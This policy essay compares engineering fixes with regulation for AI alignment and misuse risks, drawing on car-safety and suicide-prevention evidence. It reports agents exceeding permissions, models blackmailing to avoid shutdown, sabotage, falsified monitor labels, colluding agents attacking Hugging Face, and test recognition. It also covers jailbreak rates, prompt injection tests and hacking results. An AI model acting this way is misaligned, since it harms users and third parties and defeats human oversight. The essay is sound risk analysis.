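Some of the strongest objections to regulating AI now come from the history of car safety, which shows that rules can preserve a poor design. The federal airbag test used an unbelted dummy the size of an average man, and an airbag needs a lot of force to catch someone that size in time. That helps explain why early airbags killed some smaller passengers. NHTSA changed the test in 1997 to allow gentler airbags. An AI rule that named a particular kind of classifier could become obsolete much faster. Regulators can avoid some of this by specifying a result instead of a device, but the airbag rule did specify a result. The problem was how the agency measured it, and good measures are scarcer for AI safety than for car crashes.

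Companies can also shape the rules that bind them, and a company that sincerely wants regulation may still prefer a kind that suits it. Kroll and colleagues report that critics of self-regulation expect firms to adopt the appearance of safety without changing how they do business. NHTSA, a government agency, showed a milder form of this problem when it later tended to require what carmakers already did. Mashaw and Harfst think that its deference to the industry's timetable on airbags may have led to more deaths. In October 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill, which the company said would require tests, openness about the results, independent evaluation and strong security (AFP, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, 2026). *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it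 could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop.

The opposite danger is that the government captures the companies. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration able to block a laboratory's revenue can extract concessions, including over what a model may output. The Center for American Progress has the same fear about the present arrangement, but it wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. The objection is stronger against secret approval than against approval in general, and it hardly applies to incident reporting or liability, where officials do not decide what the public may use.

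Rules also cost money. By 2001 federal standards had added about $839 to the cost of a new car and about 125 pounds to its weight. Airbags accounted for nearly half the added cost. If the cost was similar for light trucks, and Americans bought about 17 million new vehicles a year, the annual total was about $14 billion. Dividing that by the 22,999 lives that NHTSA credited to its standards in 2002 gives roughly $620,000 per life, far below the several million dollars that American agencies typically consider worth spending to save one. Carmakers would have installed some of the equipment anyway, so the rules account for only part of the cost and the benefit. Nobody can yet make this calculation for AI safeguards, because developers publish little about what the safeguards cost and outsiders don't know how many incidents they fail to stop.

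## Sorting alignment risks

The five alignment risks in this section run roughly from sudden to slow. The earlier ones have a clear event to interrupt, such as an agent's command to delete a database. The last, a company's drift towards leaving its decisions to AI, has no such event. Each verdict has a confidence level. High confidence means new evidence would probably not change the verdict, and low confidence means one good experiment could.

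### Destructive actions by a single agent

Software can interrupt a destructive command from an AI agent. The best fix combines isolation, a classifier, and permissions that limit what the agent may do in the places it can reach.

Two incidents inside Anthropic show how the layers overlap. In the first, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In the second, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it tried to grant a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The classifier blocked both actions. Isolation could also have stopped the first, by leaving the public site off the list of approved destinations. Limited permissions could have stopped the second, because an agent can't grant access that its own account isn't allowed to grant.

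The classifier stopped 89 per cent of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, although independent tests with another company's model found a much smaller reduction in harm. After Apollo Research ran mock attacks, the improved classifier was tested on a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw. It caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the earlier version had caught. The improvement is a good sign because engineers could not have tuned the classifier to those attacks.

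People defeat these measures more easily than models do. A misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment put Claude models online before three of their break-ins. In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, with no barrier in place, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions on live systems. Anthropic blames the incidents on poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Better isolation addresses only the first of these three causes.

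Users will probably give a protected agent more work, but with a good classifier they would have to give it several times as much to cancel the benefit. Engineering is enough for agents that can damage only their owner's data (high confidence), because the owner has every reason to install the protection. If an agent can damage a stranger's systems, engineering works if it is required. Confidence here is moderate because the rule would depend on inspectors who can see how a company configures its tests.

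### Bad dispositions learned in training

A model's tendency to deceive or sabotage is a hazard, not an event. Changing that tendency falls under Haddon's seventh strategy and would protect every user without any effort on their part.

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the Claude 4 models did this. They concluded that safety training had left a gap because it consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so a model that had to act as an agent fell back on patterns from its pretraining data, which includes many science-fiction stories about disobedient machines. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude.

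The researchers then put Claude Sonnet 4 through different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They counted the training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
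| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The last row is the most interesting because in those conversations the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, whereas in the tests the AI had to act. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

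Training on close copies of the test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. A developer who relies on such training can end up with a model that passes the test but still has the fault the test was meant to detect.

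Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent with a large set of these texts. In further experiments, the benefit of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the developer rewards the model for good results.

Seven months later, the same company was less optimistic. Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, said in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". According to the update, efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

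The two statements are compatible, because "often" allows for Kutasov and colleagues' finding that one kind of training carried over badly and another carried over well. But their experiments used older, mostly smaller models, and they said they had no systematic evidence about how the methods would work on more capable ones. They also did not expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating. Lindsey's statement is therefore the better guide to what a developer should expect by default, though the May results are evidence that careful work can sometimes produce better results than that.

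Results from other companies are also a reason for caution. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model on documents about badly behaved AI, and the effects tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On realistic tests, a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored about the same as one trained on documents about badly behaved AI. The researchers describe these as early negative results. They suggest that the method depends on details nobody fully understands, but they don't refute the May findings, because the model and documents differed from Anthropic's.

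Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that the obvious alternative, removing the bad examples from the training data, often works surprisingly poorly. The traits they studied in Google's Gemini included blackmail in the same fictional scenario. For some small sets of prompts, the trait remained when they dropped the prompts but disappeared when they had a different model write the answers. The trait seems to have come from the model that wrote the original training answers, but the researchers still don't know which features of the text carried it.

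New faults also keep turning up. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* describes simulated workplaces in which models from several developers sabotaged code, helped with fraud, falsified the labels used to monitor other AIs and coached whistleblowers. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current models seemed pretty well aligned but that he remained very worried about future ones.

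Developers have good reason to fix faults that customers or journalists have noticed, but less reason to search for faults that nobody has found, especially when the search could delay a release. Better alignment may also encourage them to release a more capable system sooner. Engineering fixes work if they are required, and the requirement should be an outside audit that tests the system in situations the developer did not train for. Confidence in this conclusion is low because it is unclear how far even the best training carries over to new situations.

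### Failures in teams of agents

A company can give one job to several agents, with one acting as manager. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such teams behave as safely as a single agent running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, sending one home cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

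The agents were instructed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less, but no software could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first target meant catching at least 27 cases. If the software treats n patients, the average cost per patient is 500 + 35n dollars. Catching 27 cases therefore costs at least $1,445 per patient, while staying within $1,000 allows only 14 treatments and misses at least half of the cases. The agents had to decide how much safety to give up to stay closer to the budget.

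Each team had a manager and eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models, the share of cases the team's software caught was 59 percentage points lower than with a single agent's software, which meant about 16 more deaths among the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. The models ranked differently on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing the team on some other task.

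The researchers tried several remedies. Averaged over the five models, the results for the sepsis task were:

| Arrangement | Cases caught, compared with the basic team |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points more |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points more, not statistically significant |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 points more |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points more |
| Team with both a specification and a safety lead | 32 points more |

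The safety lead was one of the programmers, was responsible for the safety of the whole system, and could change any file. The manager wrote the specification before dividing up the work. Having agents review each other's code did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems.

Psychologists use the term *diffusion of responsibility* for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could also act. The agents behaved similarly. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software, to notice that it would harm patients, or to try to fix it when they did notice. Adjusting for these three behaviours shrank the single agent's lead from 24 points to 4. This is a statistical association, and another Claude model classified the behaviours and knew how each run had turned out, though it had to quote evidence. In the news task, the behaviours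 explained the gap consistently for only one model.

An agent should usually keep to its assigned task, because straying from it is the danger described under the first risk. But if every agent in a team does this, none of them looks after the team's work as a whole. Appointing a safety lead would address this, but it conflicts with limiting permissions because the lead needs broader access than the other agents. A designer could give the lead access to everything in the shared workspace and nothing outside it.

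A safety lead counts as an engineering fix here, though it sounds like an institutional change, because a designer writes the role into the software once and no person has to do anything at each use. The evidence is limited, partly because all five models were Anthropic's. The safety score rewards catching sepsis, so software that treated everyone would score perfectly, and a high score can reflect caution as well as good judgement. In the news task, one model's team was still 8 points behind under the best arrangement. On ten consulting assignments, an independent ethics lead raised the ethical ratings of Claude Opus 4.1's proposals above those of a single agent, but some of the other models had little gap to close.

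The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was a different failure, because OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart while running them in a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack lasted several days, and the agents' main motive seems to have been to find out how the evaluation was scored. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that they coordinated to pursue goals that none of them could have achieved alone.

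In the sepsis experiment the agents shared too little responsibility, whereas in the break-in they cooperated too well on something nobody had asked for. OpenAI could not have appointed a safety lead for agents it did not know were working together. The fix there is to separate the agents properly and watch for messages between them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), approves of OpenAI's practical remedies, which cover training, supervision, infrastructure and incident response, but criticises the company's own account for not reflecting on decision-making and safety culture. The criticism is fair, because people had decided how closely to watch the agents.

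In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation compares the break-in with two other recent incidents. In one, a hacking group split a campaign among several agents to get around safeguards. He concludes that the safety of individual agents often doesn't carry over to a group. The law may have a similar gap. Anita Srinivasan (2026) argues on a Berkeley law journal's blog that emerging liability rules assume a single agent.

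A company has some reason to appoint a safety lead when its own product suffers, but less when the harm falls on others, such as the other company in the break-in or patients in a hospital. Engineering works if it is required. Confidence in this is moderate for separating agents, and low for the safety lead until someone tests it on other companies' models. A company that finds its agent teams safer may also give them larger jobs, which could offset some of the safety gain, though nobody has measured how much.

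### Flattery and dependence

Researchers call a model *sycophantic* if it tells users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2023) found that AI assistants often gave appealing but inaccurate answers, and that human feedback contributed to this. Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, so if raters favor agreement even slightly too often, the training rewards it many thousands of times.

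The measurable part of the problem seems to take fairly little compute to fix. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known faults, including sycophancy. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The best methods significantly reduced the faults, and the improvement held up on a new test, in audits with longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Training a model to ignore irrelevant cues in a question, such as a hint about which answer the user favours, also reduces sycophancy (*AI Safety at the Frontier*).

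Sycophancy is a difficult case because people like it. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that chose between models based on user satisfaction or repeat visits would therefore pick the more harmful one.

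OpenAI had made a similar mistake that April with an update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback. The episode shows that public embarrassment can push a company to correct an extreme case, but milder flattery, which users enjoy and nobody complains about, would not create the same pressure.

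Dependence is harder to measure because it develops over months. In a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, 981 people used a chatbot daily. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But the researchers assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, not the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to it more. A longer trial could assign people at random to a more or less flattering model and measure whether they still seek advice from friends.

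Training against flattery is passive, and a regulator could require developers to meet a standard on tests they have not seen. The rule would have to cover all popular chatbots, because users who enjoy flattery might switch to one outside it. Users who hear that their chatbot no longer flatters might also accept its praise less critically, which would offset some of the gain. We can be moderately confident that engineering works for flattery if it is required. Dependence requires a change in behaviour or institutions, because a perfectly honest chatbot could still replace a person's friends, and companies earn more when customers come back. Our confidence in this is low because there is so little good evidence on what causes dependence.

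### The gradual handing over of decisions

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) reviews the ways people might lose control of AI. Some writers distinguish *active* loss of control, in which an AI undermines human authority, from *passive* loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. (Haddon uses these words differently.) Others contrast a sudden takeover with a gradual loss as society comes to depend on AI. Gradual, passive loss can happen even if each system does exactly what its owner asked.

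A lending example illustrates the argument that ordinary competition drives this process. Suppose a bank uses AI to decide on loans and pays a person $20 to review each decision. A wrong decision costs the bank $3,000, and reviewers catch half of the mistakes. When the AI is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, review saves the bank $30 per decision on average, which is more than it costs. When the error rate falls to 1 per cent, review saves only $15, so the bank stops paying for it. A rival that keeps its reviewers now spends $5 more per decision than they save, and it has to accept lower profits or charge its customers more.

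Nobody at either bank has decided to give up human control. If each mistake also costs an applicant $3,000, review is still worth $30 to the bank and its applicants together, but the bank counts only its own half. Organizations could make the same calculation in hiring, insurance, medicine and government. After enough of these choices, few people may still know how to make the decisions, which would make it harder for people to take them back.

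Handing decisions to AI can be defended as progress. If AI makes fewer mistakes than people, insisting on human decisions means accepting more wrong diagnoses and unfair refusals. This is a good argument for handing over many particular tasks, but a weaker defence of the total effect, because a bank considers only its own reviewers and has no reason to consider what happens when every other employer does the same.

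People can reverse a delegation that goes wrong, but only for a while. A bank that dismissed its reviewers last month can rehire them, but after ten years it would have to train new ones while its competitors operated without any.

A more practical objection is that organisations can give people reasons to stay involved. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) reports that people relied on automation less uncritically when researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This suggests that human oversight doesn't have to decline. But somebody has to hold people accountable and pay for the time they spend checking, and the bank in the example had already found that checking cost more than it saved.

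In November 2026 AI leaders argued about whether people should ever hand over power to AI. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. It also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Newsweek reported that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, and that he said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

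Amodei's distinction is useful for a single task, such as deciding on one loan, but less so in the bank example, because deciding on nearly all of a country's loans comes close to governing who can buy a house. None of the three leaders defended giving up human control, yet all of them run or lead work on systems whose customers will face the same calculation as the bank, whatever anyone says about who should be in charge.

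Engineers can help with the active kind of loss, for example by training models to accept shutdown. They can do much less about the passive kind, which has no event to interrupt and no faulty component to alter. STPA, the method of mapping who controls what, can help a single organisation notice that its oversight is weakening. But Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their version does not yet fully cover systems with no single controller, and a whole economy is such a system. Preventing passive loss requires a change in behaviour or institutions. Confidence is high that no device will be enough, but low about which institutions would work. Plausible candidates include a legal duty to name a person who answers for each important class of decisions, and regular exercises in which an organisation has to work without its AI.

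### When a model knows it is being tested

All of these verdicts depend partly on tests, and passing a test doesn't show that a fix works if the model behaved well only because it recognised the test. A model may learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to do so.

Test results can mislead badly when a model recognises some of the tests. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test and behaves well, and u the rate at which it misbehaves in the other runs. The measured rate of misbehaviour is (1 - a) × u. Suppose u is 25 per cent and a is 20 per cent, so the developer measures 20 per cent misbehaviour. If new training raises a to 80 per cent and leaves u unchanged, the measured rate falls to 5 per cent. The developer would report that training had removed three-quarters of the problem,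 although customers would be no safer.

If recognition alone explained the fall from 22 to 3 per cent in the Claude Sonnet 4 experiments, it would have had to rise from zero to about 86 per cent of runs, which seems unlikely. The models had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so they could not have read about it. But they might still have found it contrived, and recognition could explain part of the improvement.

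There is direct evidence that tests can miss misbehaviour when a model recognises them. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers suppressed the internal signal that appears when Claude Sonnet 4.5 suspects it is being tested. The model's measured misbehaviour rose from 0 to 8 per cent. The 8 per cent figure is rough, because interfering with a model's internal signals can change its behaviour in other ways, but it is probably closer to the truth than 0.

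Asking the model would not have settled the matter. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a tool in which one model turns another's internal numbers into a description and a third tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. The better the recovery, the more information the description must contain. The tool revealed cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated but did not mention it. Models' written reasoning is also becoming less informative. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

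The problem affects the five risks unequally. It affects isolation least, because a locked network holds whether or not an agent suspects a test, and training results most, because the model's own behaviour is all there is to measure. Comparisons between teams and single agents are somewhat more reliable, since both would face the same artificial task. Flattery tests can miss how a chatbot behaves after months with the same user. In the gradual handover, inflated test scores would give managers a reason to dismiss human reviewers too early.

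Recognising a test doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how their evaluation was scored, so they evidently knew they were being tested.

Developers can make tests harder to recognise, look for internal signs that a model has detected a test, and compare test results with records of real use. Anthropic has worked on the first by measuring how easily its audits can be told apart from ordinary coding sessions. Until these measures are routine, analysts should put more trust in a fix that physically limits a model than in one that improves its test scores. The confidence levels in the table reflect this.

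| Risk | Best fix | Event or hazard to act on? | Works without repeated effort? | Will people use up the gain? | Will those responsible install it? | Verdict and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions by one agent | Isolation, limited permissions and a classifier | Yes, the action | Mostly, though someone must check the settings | Only a little if the protection is strong | Yes for their own data, less so for strangers' | Engineering is enough for the owner's data (high); works if required for other people's (moderate) |
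| Bad dispositions | Training on reasons and principles, with outside audits | Yes, the disposition | Yes | Possibly, through riskier releases | For known faults, but less so for undiscovered ones | Engineering works if it is required (low) |
| Failures in agent teams | A safety lead with a written specification; separation of agents not meant to cooperate | Yes, unsafe work or unsanctioned messages | Yes, once designed in | Unknown; teams may get larger jobs | Not reliably when outsiders bear the harm | Engineering works if it is required (moderate for separation, low for the safety lead) |
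| Flattery and dependence | Training against flattery | Yes for flattery, hardly for dependence | Yes for flattery | Perhaps, if users become less critical | Not reliably, because users reward the fault | Engineering works if required for flattery (moderate); behaviour or institutions must change for dependence (low) |
| Gradual handing over of decisions | Named people who answer for decisions, and practice at working without AI | No | No | Likely, as reliable AI invites more delegation | No, because competitors gain by leaving it out | Behaviour or institutions must change (high that devices are not enough, low on which institutions would work) |

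## Sorting misuse risks

Someone who wants to misuse an AI system can study its protections, try again after a failure, and switch to another system if nothing works. Software that stops nine in ten accidents removes most of the harm they cause, but the same success rate against attacks may remove very little, because attackers can search for the attacks that still work.

OpenAI's figures on *jailbreaks* illustrate the problem. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that a model helps with something its developer trained it to refuse. According to *path to astra*, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, ten attempts would give a person a 59 per cent chance of getting through at least once with GPT-6 Astra and a 99.5 per cent chance with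 GPT-5.6 Sol.

Real attempts are not independent. A model that refuses one wording will probably refuse similar ones, but a wording that works may keep working, and people share it. In early 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack its safeguard classifiers, which had cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent in the company's own tests. Four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them using the same method on every level. That method was a better indication of the danger from a determined attacker than the 4.4 per cent success rate.

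A developer can make retrying harder. If it closed an account after three refusals, an attacker with an 8.5 per cent chance per try would succeed on about 23 per cent of accounts. OpenAI already applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher-risk, and it has made its safeguards better at connecting one conversation with another. How well these measures work depends on how hard it is to open a new account.

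### When people lose access to one means of harm

A blocked attacker may also move to another system. Injury researchers call this *displacement*. They have studied it most closely in suicide prevention, where critics argued that if one method were removed, people would simply switch to another.

The best-known case is household gas. Gas made from coal was poisonous, and from the 1950s suppliers in many countries replaced it with a safer kind, which protected everyone without any effort on their part. Lim, Buckley and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, reviewed 62 studies of this and other restrictions on poisons in 26 countries. The table shows how suicides by all other methods changed, in deaths per 100,000 people a year, calculated from the rates they report.

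| Country and period | Gas | All other methods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 1962–63 to 1970–71 | -8.65 | +0.65 | -8.00 |
| Scotland, 1962 to 1975 | -4.00 | +3.06 | -0.94 |
| Switzerland, 1954 to 1965 | -1.88 | -2.17 | -4.05 |
| Netherlands, 1962 to 1973 | -1.36 | +3.42 | +2.06 |
| Belgium, 1968–72 to 1978–81 | -0.61 | +5.93 | +5.32 |

Gas had accounted for 43 per cent of suicides in England and Wales. Deaths by other methods rose by only 8 per cent of the fall in gas deaths. Another study in the same review found that deaths by other methods rose by 28 per cent, which at these rates would put displacement closer to 40 per cent. In Scotland the figure is 77 per cent.

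Displacement cannot explain most of the rise in suicides by other methods in Belgium, which was almost ten times as large as the fall in gas deaths. Suicide was rising in Belgium and falling in Switzerland for other reasons. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, an overview of earlier reviews, counts eight countries where other methods rose after the change in gas, two where they fell and three where they stayed the same. Lim and colleagues conclude that other methods mostly followed existing trends, although the count alone might suggest that displacement is normal.

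Researchers have argued over the British figures in particular. *Trends in solids/liquids poisoning suicide rates in Taiwan* recounts that Kreitman found no compensating rise in suicides by other methods, but Gunnell and colleagues later found one among women and younger men, which offset part of the gain. Taiwan had no such rise between 1983 and 1993, when deaths from solid and liquid poisons fell sharply. In Sri Lanka, *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* found some switching to other methods after the government restricted pesticides, but it was small compared with the fall in poisonings.

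People don't switch methods more often partly because suicidal crises are usually short. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* adds that people seem to prefer a particular method, so an obstacle may delay them until the crisis passes. Those who do switch may also be more likely to survive.

An obstacle is less effective against someone who can remove it. *Firearm Storage and Firearm Suicide* (Miller, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) examined 725 suicides in American homes with guns, using a 1993 survey. Among people aged 15 to 20 whose gun storage was known, 26 of the 43 who died by firearm had lived with an unlocked gun, as had none of the seven who died in other ways. Among adults, locking the guns made no measurable difference, probably because adults had the key. The sample of young people is tiny, but the explanation is plausible. Locking up guns is also an active measure, and *Study protocol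 for a type III hybrid effectiveness-implementation trial* reports that seven in ten gun-owning families with children do not keep every gun locked and unloaded.

The evidence also suggests that AI safeguards could reduce misuse even if, as a common objection holds, criminals could already do whatever an AI system helps them do. *Suicide epidemics* studied three periods when a new suicide method spread in England and Wales or Taiwan. Overall suicide rates generally rose, so the new method seems to have added deaths as well as replacing some. An easy new means of fraud or harassment could likewise attract people who would never have bothered with the old ones.

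The comparison fits some kinds of misuse better than others. A teenager who makes a fake nude picture of a classmate may be acting on impulse, and may give up if the app is gone. A ransomware gang works for money week after week and has every reason to find a substitute. What matters then is how good the substitute is. If b is the share of harmful attempts that a safeguard blocks, d the share of blocked people who switch, and q how well their substitute works compared with the original, the harm that remains is

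(1 - b) + b × d × q

Suppose a safeguard blocks 80 per cent of attempts. If 30 per cent of the blocked attackers switch to an equally effective alternative, 44 per cent of the harm remains. If all of them switch to one that is half as effective, 60 per cent remains. For misuse risks, the third question in the procedure therefore has to cover attackers who switch as well as users who become careless.

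### Hidden instructions that hijack an agent

An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, email or file for someone else's AI agent to read and carry out. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. The agent's owner has done nothing wrong and may not notice until the attacker has stolen money or passwords.

In July 2026 Trajectory Labs tested how often such attacks succeed. Anthropic commissioned the test and published the results in its case for auto mode, the setting that replaces approval prompts with a classifier. The testers wrote 72 scenarios, which Anthropic did not see, and ran each ten times. Outside a test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as financial fraud or the theft of private data. Codex, in the table, is OpenAI's coding agent.

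| Model | Safeguard | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | None |
| Anthropic's latest models, on average | None beyond the model | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex's automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None beyond the model | 19.03% |

Hardly any attacks on the Claude models succeeded even without auto mode, so most of their protection came from the models themselves. With GPT-5.6 Sol, automatic review stopped about 69 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

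There are several reasons to be cautious about the comparison between companies. One of the companies paid for it. The testers developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than any model in the table, but Anthropic may have trained its later models to resist the attacks that fooled Opus 4.7. The testers also used their own browser tools, which lacked protections that each company builds into its own. OpenAI released a new version of its automatic review shortly before Anthropic published the figures.

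No successes in 720 attempts would normally mean that the true success rate is below about 0.4 per cent. But the attempts were ten runs each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario are much alike. If the result depends mainly on the scenario, the effective sample size is closer to 72, and attacks might succeed in as many as 4 per cent of new scenarios. A real attacker would also change the attack after each failure, which a fixed set of scenarios does not test.

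The event here is the agent's harmful action, and software can interrupt it without any effort from the user. Users will probably respond to better protection by letting their agents read more strangers' messages and hold more passwords. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they would have to expose the agent to about 3.3 times as many attacks to cancel the benefit of the review.

Displacement works differently here because the attacker doesn't choose the victim's software. If one company protects its agents well, attackers may turn to another company's customers, but the first company's customers stay safe. A developer that neglects the problem mainly endangers its own customers, who can switch to another developer. Engineering is enough for agents that hold only their owner's data and money (moderate confidence). Protection would have to be compulsory for agents that an attacker could turn against other people,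 for the same reason as for agents that could damage a stranger's systems by accident.

### Cyberattack

Developers can reduce the hacking knowledge in a model, limit who may use it, or help targets defend themselves. Events in late 2026 provide some evidence about each approach.

In October the Chinese laboratory Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to publish for anyone to download. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5 per cent of tasks and the released version solved 81 per cent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 per cent. Removing the material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but eliminated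 only about a sixth of the gain since K3.

The cuts may have come too late in training to do more. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that the new model seems to have the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. General programming skill also carries over to hacking, so a developer can't remove one without damaging the other. Filtering should work better on a subject that overlaps little with what most customers want.

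Moonshot reports that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 per cent on the same test. An attacker who found Kimi slightly too weak could download DeepSeek's model instead, so q in the formula is above 1 and the filter on its own protects almost nobody. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid extending what freely available models can do. If every open developer did the same, the capabilities available to attackers through open models would stop growing, but a single developer that didn't would extend them for everyone.

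The strongest closed models can do much more. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Only in April had any model completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

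| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get these results. A set-up error also gave the models extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network during the attack. The results still show how much now depends on the safeguards, because almost any criminal could afford $168.

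The missing defenders matter because AI attackers are not yet good at hiding. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100 per cent of tests of finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests of evading detection, it succeeded in only 52 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its attacks also failed against fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with AISI's result, though the two organisations probably define a hardened target differently.

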